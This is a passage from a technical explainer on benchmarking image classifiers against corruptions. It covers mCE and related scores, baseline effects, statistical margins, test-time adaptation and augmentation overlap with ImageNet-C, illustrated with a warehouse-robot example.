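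| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the mCE fell by almost a quarter, but the relative mCE rose. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the gains came mostly from better general accuracy and that corruption robustness in itself had barely changed. The newest networks they tested did not fit this pattern. DenseNet-121 made more errors than ResNet-50 on clean photographs but fewer on corrupted ones, and the large ResNeXt-101 had a clearly lower mCE and relative mCE than AlexNet.

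The conclusion about AlexNet and ResNet-50 also depends on what "relative" means. Multiplying each published corruption error by AlexNet's average error for that type recovers ResNet-50's actual error rates, apart from rounding:

| Average over the 15 types | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on damaged images | 78.9% | 61.0% | ResNet-50 |
| Rise above clean error | 35.4 points | 37.1 points | AlexNet |
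| Share of clean accuracy kept (rPC) | 37% | 51% | ResNet-50 |
| Error as a multiple of clean error | 1.8 | 2.6 | AlexNet |

ResNet-50 lost slightly more points than AlexNet but kept a much larger share of its accuracy, so by rPC it would have been clearly more robust. Relative mCE puts accurate networks at a disadvantage when the damage is severe, because they have more points to lose. If a corruption wiped out every picture, both networks would be wrong about 99.9% of the time, and ResNet-50 would get a relative corruption error of 135% even though both were only guessing. AlexNet was close to that point under impulse noise, where its average error was 92.3%. Hendrycks and Dietterich's results show that ResNet-50 still failed on most damaged images, but not that its only progress was in clean accuracy.

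Absolute and relative scores still disagree on newer systems. *Robo3D* (2023), which tests systems that recognise objects in LiDAR scans, found that corruption error often fell as accuracy on the task rose, while resilience scores stayed flat or got worse. Saxena and colleagues divide a vision-language model's drop in accuracy by its visual gain, which is its accuracy with the clean picture minus its accuracy with no picture. On MMMU-Pro, InternVL3.5-8B had the third-best mCE of nine models but the second-worst average on this relative score.

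### One name for several formulas

Papers use these names for different calculations. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) uses a baseline that is always wrong, an option that Hendrycks and Dietterich allow. The mCE is then the average error, 40% for A and 42% for B in fog. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (2021) leaves out the baseline, and its relative mCE is the average error minus the clean error. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks to Common Corruptions* (2022), which deals with microscope images of tissue, divides the average error by the clean error to get the relative corruption error. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026) keeps the names mPC and rPC but computes them from errors, so lower values are better.

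| | Name | Calculation | A in fog | B in fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Dietterich | relative CE | rise in error ÷ baseline's rise | 100% | 40% |
| *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* | relative mCE | average error − clean error | 30 points | 12 points |
| *Benchmarking the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks to Common Corruptions* | relative CE | average error ÷ clean error | 4.0 | 1.4 |
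| Michaelis and colleagues | rPC | average performance ÷ clean performance | 67% | 83% |
| Brandt and colleagues | rPC | average error ÷ clean error | 4.0 | 1.4 |

Two papers that use the same formula may still put different numbers into it. Fischer and Alemi note in *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) that researchers have prepared the ImageNet-C images in slightly different ways, and they name the paper from which they took AlexNet's error rates. They also report the plain average error, which doesn't depend on AlexNet's errors, alongside the mCE. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) lists AlexNet's error for every corruption type so that others can divide by the same values.

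### Flip probability on image sequences

To measure perturbation robustness, the steadiness of a model's answers, Hendrycks and Dietterich built a second collection, ImageNet-P. Each sequence in it has more than 30 frames, made by applying one of ten slight perturbations to a single ImageNet photograph. The perturbations are two kinds of noise, two kinds of blur, snow, brightness, shifting, rotation, tilting and scaling. In a shifting sequence, the picture slides sideways by one pixel per frame.

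The flip probability is the share of steps at which the model's top answer changes. For *m* sequences of *n* frames each, it is

$$\mathrm{FP}=\frac{1}{m(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=2}^{n}\mathbf{1}\!\left[f(x^{(i)}_j)\neq f(x^{(i)}_{j-1})\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the answer for frame *j* of sequence *i* differs from the answer for the frame before, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the robot's network labels six frames forklift, forklift, pallet, forklift, forklift, forklift. The answer changes at two of the five steps, so the flip probability is 40%. Noise sequences have a different rule. Their frames are separate noisy copies of one clean picture and have no natural order, so each is compared with the clean first frame. By that rule the same six labels give one flip in five, or 20%.

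Dividing a model's flip probability by AlexNet's gives its flip rate, and averaging over the ten perturbations gives the mean flip rate, which was 72.8% for ResNet-18 and 58.0% for ResNet-50. The top-5 distance is a stricter measure that rises when a model's five most likely answers change places. The two measures can disagree, as when batch normalisation made VGG-19 less steady by top-5 distance, which rose from 78.6% to 80.5% of AlexNet's, but slightly steadier by flip rate, which fell from 66.9% to 65.1%. The flip rate is the relevant measure for a robot that acts only on the top answer.

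### How the baseline can decide the ranking

When a score covers several corruption types, the choice of baseline can change the order of the models, even though every model's results are divided by the same baseline. Suppose the engineer also tests A and B with motion blur and in dim light, and has two old networks that could serve as the baseline.

| Average error over the five levels | Fog | Motion blur | Dim light | Average |
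|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 50% | 12% | 34.0% |
| Model B | 42% | 33% | 31% | 35.3% |
| First baseline | 70% | 60% | 45% | 58.3% |
| Second baseline | 70% | 40% | 80% | 63.3% |

With the first baseline, A has an mCE of 55.7% and B has 61.3%. With the second, A has 65.7% and B has 60.4%, so B now scores better, although neither model has changed. The second baseline has a small error on blur, and dividing by it gives more weight to A's weakness there.

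In ImageNet-C, AlexNet's average error is 56.5% for brightness changes and 92.3% for impulse noise. One extra point of error on brightness therefore adds 1.6 times as much to a model's mCE as one extra point on impulse noise. In the relative mCE the factor is nearly four, because AlexNet's error rises by 13.0 points for brightness and 48.8 for impulse noise. These weights follow from the strengths and weaknesses of one network from 2012, not from a judgment that brightness matters more.

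Saxena and colleagues used the model with the lowest clean accuracy on each question set as the baseline, which was Gemma 3 for MMBench and Molmo2-8B for MMMU-Pro. InternVL3.5-14B has an mCE of 92.0% on MMBench and 85.0% on MMMU-Pro. Because the divisors come from different models, the lower figure doesn't show that InternVL3.5-14B handled corruption better on MMMU-Pro.

A tester can avoid the problem by adding up the errors over all types before dividing. A then beats B whatever the baseline. The geometric mean, which is the cube root of the product of the three ratios, also gives the same order with every baseline. Brandt and colleagues use it to combine relative scores from several datasets. However, one very small error pulls the mean down a lot, and it cannot handle the negative values that relative corruption error sometimes takes.

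### Weighting by exposure

The usual scores give all corruption types and levels equal weight, although Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition of corruption robustness calls for real-world frequencies, as does the one in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Spatial-Temporal Models Against Corruptions* (2021). A tester who has some idea of the true frequencies can put them back in:

$$\bar E=\sum_{c,s}w_{c,s}\,E_{s,c}\qquad\text{with}\quad \sum_{c,s}w_{c,s}=1$$

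Suppose the robot could work at either of two sites. At the first, it drives fast, and 70% of its damaged frames have motion blur, 20% are dim and 10% are foggy. The second is a dark hall, where 80% of the damaged frames are dim, 10% have motion blur and 10% are foggy. At both sites, the five severity levels are equally common within each type of damage.

| Error on damaged frames | Equal weights | Fast robot | Dark hall |
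|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 34.0% | 41.4% | 18.6% |
| Model B | 35.3% | 33.5% | 32.3% |

With equal weights, the two models are nearly tied, but B is clearly better for the fast robot and A is far better for the dark hall.

All of these scores leave out clean frames, which can change the decision again. If only one frame in five is damaged, A's overall error for the fast robot is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 41.4%, or 16.3%, compared with 30.7% for B. B becomes the better choice only if about 72% or more of all frames are damaged. For most cameras the share is far lower, so a modest loss of clean accuracy can easily add more errors than a large gain in robustness removes.

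Equal weights also let some weaknesses count several times. Three of ImageNet-C's 15 corruption types are kinds of pixel noise, and results on them tend to correlate. ResNet-50's corruption errors on the three, for example, are 80%, 82% and 83%. A model that learns to ignore pixel noise can therefore improve on a fifth of the score at once. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) measures how far two corruptions overlap in this sense and argues that benchmark designers should consider this overlap when choosing corruptions, which they usually do without any objective criterion.

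A worse average can also hide an improvement on one type of corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich ran a denoising program on the images before classification, and ResNet-50's mCE rose from 76.7% to 82.1%. They suspect that the program slightly blurred images that had no noise, which outweighed the gain on noisy ones. An engineer whose camera images are corrupted mainly by noise might still want the program and should look at the noise results alone.

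*A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (2021) points out that corruptions differ in their consequences as well as their frequency. For the robot, mistaking a person for an empty aisle is far worse than mistaking a pallet for a forklift, yet each counts as one error. A tester can weight each kind of mistake by its severity, but this requires knowing which wrong answer the model gave, which an error rate does not record. To estimate how often each corruption occurs, the review suggests using image measurements such as PSNR or the metadata cameras store with each picture. Both kinds of re-weighting need the detailed results, so nobody else can do either if a tester publishes only the mCE.

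### Scores for the worst case

A model can lose little accuracy on average and still lose a lot on one type of corruption. Across 133 corrupted versions of MMBench, Qwen3-VL-30B lost less than two points on average but 29.4 points on the worst one. Saxena and colleagues therefore also report the largest drop and the share of settings in which a model loses more than a tenth of its accuracy on clean inputs. Qwen3-VL-30B lost that much in 5 of the 133 settings.

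*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) uses a maximum instead of an average. It tests programs that predict future values, such as a wind turbine's output, from faulty sensor readings. For each of eight faults, it divides the error on faulty readings by the error on clean readings, and the largest of the eight ratios is the score. The paper reports this score with the clean error and the actual error under the worst fault, because a large clean error can make the ratio look good. It averages over severity before taking the maximum, so the score can partly hide a collapse that occurs only at the highest severity.

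Brandt and colleagues propose a score that leaves nothing to average out. They study virtual sensing, which means estimating a quantity that is hard to measure, such as the temperature of a tyre, from other sensors. The simplest possible estimate is the mean of the training data, whatever the sensors read. The baseline crossing severity is the lowest severity at which any single fault makes the model no better than this guess:

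$$s_{\text{cross}}=\min_{d,\,k}\ \min\left\{s:\ \mathrm{RMSE}_{d,k,s}\ \geq\ \mathrm{RMSE}_{\text{naive}}\right\}$$

Here *d* is the type of fault, *k* is the affected sensor channel, and RMSE is the root of the average squared error. The severity *s* runs from 0.05 to 1 in twenty steps. Higher scores are better, but if the model always outperforms the guess, the score is undefined and the table shows a dash.

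A label such as "forklift" has no mean, but a classifier can be compared with a program that always gives the most common answer. If half the robot's test frames show an empty aisle, the program that always answers "empty aisle" has an error of 50%. Suppose A's errors under motion blur are 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70%. A then crosses the line at level 3 in blur and at level 4 in fog, so its score is 3. B reaches 50% only at level 5 in fog, and its score is 5. (The fixed answer is useless for safety, since the robot would drive into people, so a model that has not crossed the line may still be dangerous.)

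In the tests by Saxena and colleagues, the natural equivalent of the guess is the model's accuracy without any picture. On MMMU-Pro, damaging the pictures slightly improved Qwen3-VL-4B's score on average, so it ranked best of the nine models by the relative measure. Yet under strong enlargement and strong elastic distortion, it scored lower than with no picture.

Taking a minimum gives the baseline crossing severity several weaknesses. It depends on the clean error as well as on robustness, because a small increase in error is enough to make a model that barely beats the guess on clean data do worse than the guess. It also tends to get worse as the number of tests grows. With ten faults and twenty severities, a dataset with 6 sensor channels gives 1,200 chances to cross the baseline and one with 33 channels gives 6,600, so values from different datasets are hard to compare. And since a single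 cell of the grid decides the score, sampling error in that cell can move the score by several steps.

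## Running a valid test

All these scores depend on correct numbers in the corruption grid. Some mistakes, such as testing two models on slightly different images, don't show in the final score. Hendrycks and Dietterich set out the core of a sound procedure, which is to take a trained classifier, measure its clean error, test it on every corruption type at every level, and only then combine the results. The steps below follow this procedure, with some added precautions.

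1. Freeze the model, including the way it resizes its input and any threshold for answering "person". A tester who keeps adjusting these after seeing test results fits the model to the test.
2. List the training data and every alteration that the engineers applied to it. Otherwise nobody can tell whether fog was new to the model.
3. Make the damaged images once and keep them. If each model gets a fresh set, part of the difference between two models is a difference between two sets of images.
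4. Measure the clean error and compare it with the expected value. If a network with a known clean error of 24% comes out at 30%, there is a fault in the set-up, such as swapped colour channels, and in later cells the same fault would look like sensitivity to corruption.
5. Run every cell and save the model's answer for every image. This stops the tester from dropping awkward corruptions, and a proper comparison of two models needs the individual answers.
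6. Work out how far chance could have moved the results before ranking any models.
7. Publish the clean error, the full grid, the saved answers and the code, so that other people can find mistakes and calculate whichever score suits their purpose.

### What the model may train on

The test should measure how well a model handles corruptions it was not trained on. Hendrycks and Dietterich point out that people handle new corruptions easily, such as a photo filter they haven't seen before. A classifier trained on ImageNet-C's fog might learn only what the fog generated by its software looks like, so its score would overstate how well it handles other kinds of fog.

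Their rule is therefore that the ImageNet-C images are for testing only. Researchers may train on ImageNet's training set and on any other data they like. They may also use data augmentation, which means altering training images at random so that the network learns to ignore the alterations. Cropping and mirroring are fine, and so are distortions outside the test, such as uniform noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test corruptions but don't forbid it, and anyone who does so should say so clearly. (Uniform noise looks a lot like Gaussian noise, so a model can follow the rule and still train on something close to the test.)

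The test corruptions can also influence a model without entering its training data. Suppose an engineer trains twenty versions of the robot's network and keeps the one with the best ImageNet-C score. The engineer has then used the test to choose the model, and the winning score is too optimistic. For decisions like this, Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four held-out corruption types, one for each group:

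| Group | Held-out type | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | speckle noise | adds noise that tends to be stronger in brighter pixels |
| Blur | Gaussian blur | replaces each pixel with a weighted average in which nearer neighbours count more |
| Weather | spatter | covers parts of the picture with rain or mud |
| Digital | saturate | makes the colours stronger or weaker |

The engineer can compare the twenty versions on these four types and then test the best version once on the other 15. Applying the four types to photographs held back from the training set is safer, because a choice based on the test photographs could still favour a network that happens to do well on them.

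Researchers can also break the training rule by accident. Fischer and Alemi trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and tested them on CIFAR-10-C, a version of its 10,000 test images with the same corruption types as ImageNet-C. They trained with AutoAugment, a ready-made set of random image alterations, and learned only afterward that its default settings for CIFAR-10 include changes in brightness and contrast, which are two of the test corruptions. They warned readers not to compare their scores with those in other papers. Their own two networks, with mCEs of 61.2% and 52.0%, could still be compared with each other because both had trained with the same alterations. The disclosure should list the individual alterations, because most readers would not notice the problem from the name "AutoAugment" alone.

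### The file-format trap

In 2019, *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* reported results for two copies of Inception v3, an image classifier. One had ordinary training, and the other trained on images with added Gaussian noise, whose strength varied at random up to a standard deviation of 0.4. The researchers tested both networks on images they corrupted and passed straight to the network in memory, and on the corrupted JPEG files that Hendrycks and Dietterich had released. On the strongest Gaussian noise, the noise-trained network classified 57% of the in-memory images correctly but only 10% of the JPEG files, though people can hardly see the difference between the two versions. In one example, it identified a space shuttle with 99% confidence but classified the compressed copy as a submarine.

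| Accuracy | Ordinary training | Noise training | Lead of noise training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, all levels, in memory | 40.3% | 67.5% | 27.2 points |
| Gaussian noise, all levels, JPEG | 36.6% | 40.3% | 3.7 points |
| Fog, level 1, in memory | 67.3% | 65.1% | −2.1 points |
| Fog, level 1, JPEG | 61.3% | 62.9% | +1.6 points |

The file format nearly eliminated the benefit that noise training gave on noisy pictures, and in light fog it changed which network was better. The ranking also reversed at levels 2 and 3 of fog and at levels 1 to 3 of contrast, although by less than half a point at level 3 of each.

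The paper attributes the drop to compression artefacts. Gaussian noise changes every pixel independently, and the noise-trained network had learned to cope with that kind of noise. JPEG compression rounds off fine patterns, so the errors in neighbouring pixels become related and the noise no longer resembles the noise in training. The network with ordinary training had never learned to handle independent noise, which would explain why it lost only 3.7 points. A tester could check this explanation by saving the in-memory pictures as JPEG files, changing nothing else, and running the network again. CIFAR-10-C doesn't have the problem because it comes as uncompressed arrays.

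A tester usually needs the released JPEG files to compare results with published ImageNet-C scores. A test for the warehouse robot should copy what happens in its camera. Sensor noise arises before compression, so if the camera sends compressed video, the tester should add the noise before compressing. If the network receives raw frames, applying the corruptions in memory is more realistic.

The order of resizing and adding noise matters for a similar reason. Suppose the camera delivers frames 896 pixels wide and the network takes images 224 pixels wide. If the program adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 to the large frame and then shrinks it by averaging blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, much of the noise cancels out and its standard deviation falls to 0.025. If the program shrinks the frame first, the noise stays at 0.10. The second test is far harder, although testers would report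 "σ = 0.10" for both.

A tester should also fix and report the random seed, the number that starts the program's random number generator. The same seed and program produce the same cloud patterns and noise, so every model gets identical images. Repeating the test with a few other seeds shows how much the result depends on the seed.

The code version also needs recording, because corruption programs rely on third-party image software that changes over time. The 2019 researchers could not run motion blur, snow or frost in memory because they had trouble installing some of that software. Their in-memory average therefore leaves out these three corruptions, while their JPEG average includes them, so the two averages are not comparable. The safest record is a copy of the corrupted images themselves, saved in a lossless format.

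### How far chance can move a result

If a model is right on a share *p* of *n* independent test images, the 95% margin of error is about

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Suppose the engineer has 500 foggy frames and the network labels half of them correctly. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/500), or 4.4 percentage points, so the network's accuracy on such frames could plausibly be from 45.6% to 54.4%. The same margin applies to a robot that completes half of 500 trials. At the same accuracy, the margin for each corruption type and severity level is 1.0 point with the 10,000 images of CIFAR-10-C and 0.4 points with the 50,000 of ImageNet-C.

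The formula is unreliable when errors are very rare. If the network misses nobody in 500 frames, the formula gives a margin of zero, but a network that misses one person in 170 would get the same result about one time in twenty. Frames from a single video clip also contain much less information than the same number of separate scenes, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

The cells of the grid are not independent either, because every cell contains the same photographs. A person half hidden behind a pallet is hard to recognise in a clean frame and harder still in fog, noise or blur. With 500 frames, the 75 cells contain 37,500 answers, and entering that number into the formula gives a margin of 0.5 points for the average accuracy. This is too small. If there are *K* cells and the answers for the same frame in two different cells have an average correlation ρ, the grid is worth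 only

$$\frac{nK}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

independent answers. With ρ = 0.3, this comes to about 1,600 answers and a margin of 2.4 points.

The tester can use the bootstrap to find the interval without estimating ρ. This involves drawing 500 frames at random from the original 500, allowing repeats, keeping all 75 answers for each frame drawn, and recalculating the score. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the recalculated scores gives the interval. The bootstrap also works for mCE and the other scores, as long as the tester redraws whole frames rather than single answers.

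Two models should be compared image by image. Suppose network A is right on 400 of the 500 foggy frames and network B on 375, a lead of 5 points for A. If A and B had been tested on separate sets of frames, the margin on that lead would be 5.2 points, and the lead could be due to chance. But both networks labelled the same frames, so the tester can look only at the frames where exactly one of them was right. Say A alone was right on 40 frames and B alone on 15. The margin is then

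$$\pm\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

with *b* = 40 and *c* = 15, which gives 2.9 points. A's lead is between about 2 and 8 points. If the networks were equally good, the 55 disagreements would split like coin tosses, and a split as uneven as 40 to 15 would occur about once in a thousand tests. The published accuracies alone, 80% and 75%, are not enough for this calculation.

### Models that adapt during the test

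Some systems adjust themselves to the test images as they arrive, without using any labels. This is test-time adaptation, and the simplest version relies on batch normalisation. A network with this step rescales each internal signal *g*:

$$\hat g=\gamma\,\frac{g-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

Here μ and σ are the signal's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are constants that the network learned in training. Normally μ and σ also date from training. Fog shifts the internal signals, so the stored values no longer fit. An adapting system recalculates μ and σ from the current batch of foggy images, which brings the signals back to roughly the range that the rest of the network can handle. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey, also describes a blend for small batches:

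$$\hat\mu=\frac{N_0}{N_0+n}\,\mu_{\text{train}}+\frac{n}{N_0+n}\,\mu_{\text{batch}}$$

with *n* test images and a constant $N_0$ that sets how much the training value counts. TENT, a widely used method, recalculates μ and σ and also changes γ and β so that the network gives more confident answers. This helps when most of the answers are right, but it can reinforce wrong ones.

Adaptation can reduce error substantially. At level 5 of ImageNet-C, the survey lists an error of 82.0% for ResNet-50 without adaptation, 65.2% with recalculated statistics and 62.5% with TENT. The adapted scores still belong in a separate column, beside those of the same network without adaptation. An adapting system has already processed other images with the same fog when it labels a new one, so its score doesn't show how it would handle the first foggy frame. Its answer for an image also depends on the images that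 came with it or before it, so reordering the images can change the score.

Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, ran the same network with and without adaptation on all 75 cells of CIFAR-10-C, in batches of 200. TENT raised accuracy from 56.5% to 81.4% at level 5, but only from 86.9% to 90.9% at level 1. TENT did worse than the unadapted network in six cells, and recalculating statistics alone did worse in seven. These were mild cases of brightness, fog, contrast and defocus blur, where the unadapted network was already right at least 90% of the time. TENT lost 1.1 points under the mildest brightness change, which is more than chance would normally produce with 10,000 images.

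On average, TENT gained 13.3 points and recalculated statistics gained 12.2. Guha Majumdar and Saha don't rank the two because their 95% intervals overlap (10.3 to 16.3 and 9.4 to 15.1). But they calculated these intervals by resampling the 75 cells, not the images, so the intervals are wide mainly because adaptation helps some cells much more than others. Both methods share this variation, so most of it would cancel out in a direct comparison. TENT was ahead at every level, by 0.5 points at level 1 and 1.9 at level 5, and an image-by-image comparison would probably confirm its lead.

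Batch size affects the methods differently. On six corruption types at levels 3 and 5, accuracy with recalculated statistics rose from 82.3% with batches of 32 to 83.6% with batches of 512, because a larger batch gives a better estimate of μ and σ. TENT peaked at 85.1% with batches of 128 and fell to 84.8% with 512. One possible reason is that TENT updates the network once per batch, so 10,000 images produce 313 updates in batches of 32 but only 20 in batches of 512.

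A robot with one camera receives one frame at a time. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (Hwang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) reports an accuracy of 46.7% for TENT on single images at level 5 of CIFAR-10-C. Guha Majumdar and Saha's network had the same architecture and reached 81.4% with TENT in batches of 200, and 56.5% without adaptation. The two studies may differ in other settings, but the gap is so large that an adapted score means little without its batch size.

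Hwang and colleagues also varied the order of the images on level 5 of ImageNet-C, again one image at a time. They either shuffled the images or presented them class by class, and either restored the original network before each corruption type or let it keep adapting through all 15. EATA and SAR resemble TENT but skip unreliable images, and OriTTA is Hwang and colleagues' own method.

| Average accuracy | Restored, shuffled | Restored, by class | Not restored, shuffled | Not restored, by class |
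|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 24.1% | 24.9% | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| EATA | 38.2% | 30.8% | 27.3% | 7.6% |
| SAR | 35.9% | 35.9% | 12.7% | 21.6% |
| OriTTA | 49.6% | 49.0% | 40.8% | 42.0% |

If the original network isn't restored before each corruption type, a method's score on one type depends on the types that came before it. TENT scored 53.8% on JPEG compression, the last type in the usual order, when it started from the original network, but 0.8% when it had already gone through the other 14 types. The 0.8% doesn't measure how TENT handles compression, because the network had already collapsed at the second type, shot noise. According to the survey, most studies use the same fixed order, which methods can implicitly exploit, so a tester should try several orders.

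Guha Majumdar and Saha saw no collapse when they ran TENT without restoration, but they used batches, and their stream of 256 batches was fairly short. The survey reports that TENT's error on CIFAR-10-C can exceed 50% after ten rounds through the corruptions. Recalculating statistics can't build up errors like this if each batch replaces the previous values. In Guha Majumdar and Saha's stream, recalculation scored exactly 72.46% on Gaussian noise both times the noise appeared.

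Collapse can also depend on the random order of the images. Hwang and colleagues repeated the shuffled fog test with 100 seeds, restoring the network before each run. Three recent methods, DeYO, SaTeen and ReCAP, fell below 5% accuracy in 66, 62 and 33 of the runs. DeYO's mean accuracy was 21.0% with a standard deviation of 25.2 points, so hardly any run had an accuracy near the mean. Each run counts as one trial, however many images it contains. A collapse rate of 33% has a margin of error of about 29 points with ten seeds and 9 points with 100.

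*Tempora* (2026) gives the details that a report on adaptation should specify: it tests a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C at level 5, shuffles the images and feeds them in batches of 64, restores the network before each corruption type, and uses default settings for every method. It also states that the results come from a single seed. If a method collapses in a third of its runs, a test with one seed has a two-in-three chance of missing the problem.

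## Whether a good score carries over to new corruptions

Suppose the warehouse robot's network has a low error on all 15 ImageNet-C corruption types in a valid test. The engineer would like to conclude that the network is robust and will also cope with corruptions that weren't in the test, such as steam from a loading dock, a scratched lens or a flickering lamp. That conclusion is justified only if the 15 types are a fair sample of everything that can happen to a picture. It fails if the network's training resembled those 15 types more closely than it resembled other damage, or if networks react differently to simulated and real damage.

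### Training on look-alikes

Researchers who follow the training rule keep the test corruptions out of their data augmentation. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed with a small experiment why this may not be enough. They trained several networks on CIFAR-10, using one type of image alteration for each network and overlaying randomly altered copies of each picture. They then tested the networks on motion blur, which none of them had been trained on. Networks trained on geometric alterations did much better than a network with no such training, but networks trained on colour changes did not. Shifted copies of a picture look like a blur when overlaid, so the first group had in effect trained on images similar to the test corruption.

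To measure how alike two alterations are, Mintun and colleagues used a trained network as a measuring instrument. The network's last hidden layer turns a picture *x* into a list of numbers, its features $\hat f(x)$. An alteration *t* changes these numbers, and its average effect over a fixed set of pictures $\mathbb{D}_S$ gives the alteration a position in the feature space:

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in \mathbb{D}_S}\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big]$$

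Two alterations with nearby positions have similar effects on the network, even if the programs that produce them have nothing in common. The minimal sample distance (MSD) then compares a whole augmentation scheme with a corruption:

$$d_{\mathrm{MSD}}(p_a,p_c)=\min_{a\in\mathbb{A}}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_c}[f(c)]\big\|$$

Here $\mathbb{A}$ is a set of 100,000 alterations drawn at random from the scheme $p_a$, and the second term is the average position of the corruption $p_c$. The MSD is the distance from the corruption to the closest alteration in the set.

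Suppose the features have only two dimensions and fog sits at (6, 0). Scheme P always produces alterations at (3, 0). Scheme Q produces colour changes at (0, 4) nine times out of ten and a whitish haze at (6, 1) the tenth time. Q's MSD to fog is 1 and P's is 3, so Q should prepare a network better for fog. Comparing averages would favour P, because Q's average position is about 6.5 from fog.

Mintun and colleagues chose the closest alteration because networks can learn from rare examples. When they trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur and tested them on impulse noise, the error stayed low until the share of impulse noise was almost zero. The distance between averages rose steadily as that share fell, so it predicted the error poorly.

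The main experiment used nine common alterations, five geometric and four of colour, and tested all 512 schemes that can be made by including or leaving out each one. A network was trained with each scheme, and its error on each CIFAR-10-C corruption type was compared with the scheme's MSD to that type. The rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 types, so schemes with a lower MSD generally led to fewer errors. Adding "solarize", an alteration that puts bright pixels into the picture, brought a scheme much closer to impulse noise and hardly changed its distance to motion blur. Sideways shifts instead brought it much closer to motion blur, with little effect on its distance to impulse noise. Brightness was one of the exceptions to the correlation, possibly because pictures already differ so much in brightness that one average position describes the corruption badly.

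The evidence is fairly strong for this setting because the 512 networks differed only in their augmentation. But it covers only small photographs and one kind of network, and the distance was less reliable for some published methods. For example, the distance did not predict how well networks trained with AutoAugment handle fog.

### Ten deliberately different corruptions

If look-alikes explain much of the progress on ImageNet-C, the gains should shrink on corruptions unlike any in it. Mintun and colleagues programmed 30 new types, including warps, blurs, colour distortions, noise and obscuring patterns, and selected the ten farthest from ImageNet-C in the feature space. They set the severity levels so that an ordinary ResNet-50 made about as many errors as on ImageNet-C, and they fixed the selection before looking at any augmentation method's results. They called the new collection ImageNet-C̄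 (read "C-bar").

| Training of the ResNet-50 | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C̄ | Share of the gain that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 65% |
| Stylized-ImageNet (repaints photographs in the style of artworks) | 52.4% | 55.8% | 33% |
| AugMix (overlays chains of simple alterations) | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60% |
| Patch Gaussian (adds noise to a square patch) | 49.3% | 56.6% | 13% |
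| DeepAugment (distorts pictures with a second network) | 46.6% | 51.0% | 58% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 55% |

(The last column divides the gain over ordinary training on ImageNet-C̄ by the gain on ImageNet-C. The two DeepAugment networks also differ from the others in their training settings, so augmentation may not account for their whole gain.)

AugMix and Patch Gaussian score equally well on ImageNet-C. On the new corruptions, AugMix keeps more than half of its advantage over ordinary training, while Patch Gaussian keeps almost none. An engineer could not have told from the ImageNet-C scores alone which method would handle unforeseen corruptions better.

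Even AugMix's remaining gain is uneven, since nearly half of it comes from a single corruption type, blue sample noise, where the error fell by 25.4 points. On four of the other nine types, the error fell by 0.3 points or less, or rose. Blue sample noise is also the least novel of the ten because it resembles impulse noise, and Mintun and colleagues suspect that their distance measure is inaccurate for it. Without blue sample noise and the checkerboard pattern, the error would be 57.4% for ordinary training, 57.3% for AutoAugment, 57.2% for Patch Gaussian and 54.3% for AugMix.

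ImageNet-C̄ does not seem to be simply a harder test than ImageNet-C. Of five other models, which did not depend mainly on augmentation, none had an error more than 1.1 percentage points higher on ImageNet-C̄. The error of the small network EfficientNet-B0 fell from 55.7% on ImageNet-C to 53.4% on ImageNet-C̄, and that of a small vision transformer fell from 44.5% to 41.1%.

Mintun and colleagues suggest treating corruption types as the examples in a second learning problem. The augmentations are the training set, often of only about ten, and the 15 corruption types are the test set. In any other learning problem, researchers would use separate data to choose between methods. Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four held-out types for this purpose, but these are too similar to the 15 test types for researchers to tell whether a method works on anything else. An engineer who wants to know how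 the robot's network handles unfamiliar corruptions should hold out types that look unlike both the training alterations and the main test.

These figures are now mostly of historical interest, because they describe networks that were trained on about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs and were shown damaged images only through augmentation. One of the five comparison models was instead trained on about a billion Instagram pictures, and it had the lowest errors of the five, 38.1% on ImageNet-C and 39.2% on ImageNet-C̄. Most leading vision models have since been trained on collections of that size.

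### When the training data covers the web

The training rule assumes that researchers know what the training data contains. LAION-400M and LAION-2B hold hundreds of millions and billions of captioned pictures that a program gathered from the web, and nobody has looked through them. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION for pictures with ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found blurred, noisy, foggy and pixelated ones. A model trained on such pictures may do well on ImageNet-C because it trained on the same corruptions, and in that case its score doesn't show how it handles new ones.

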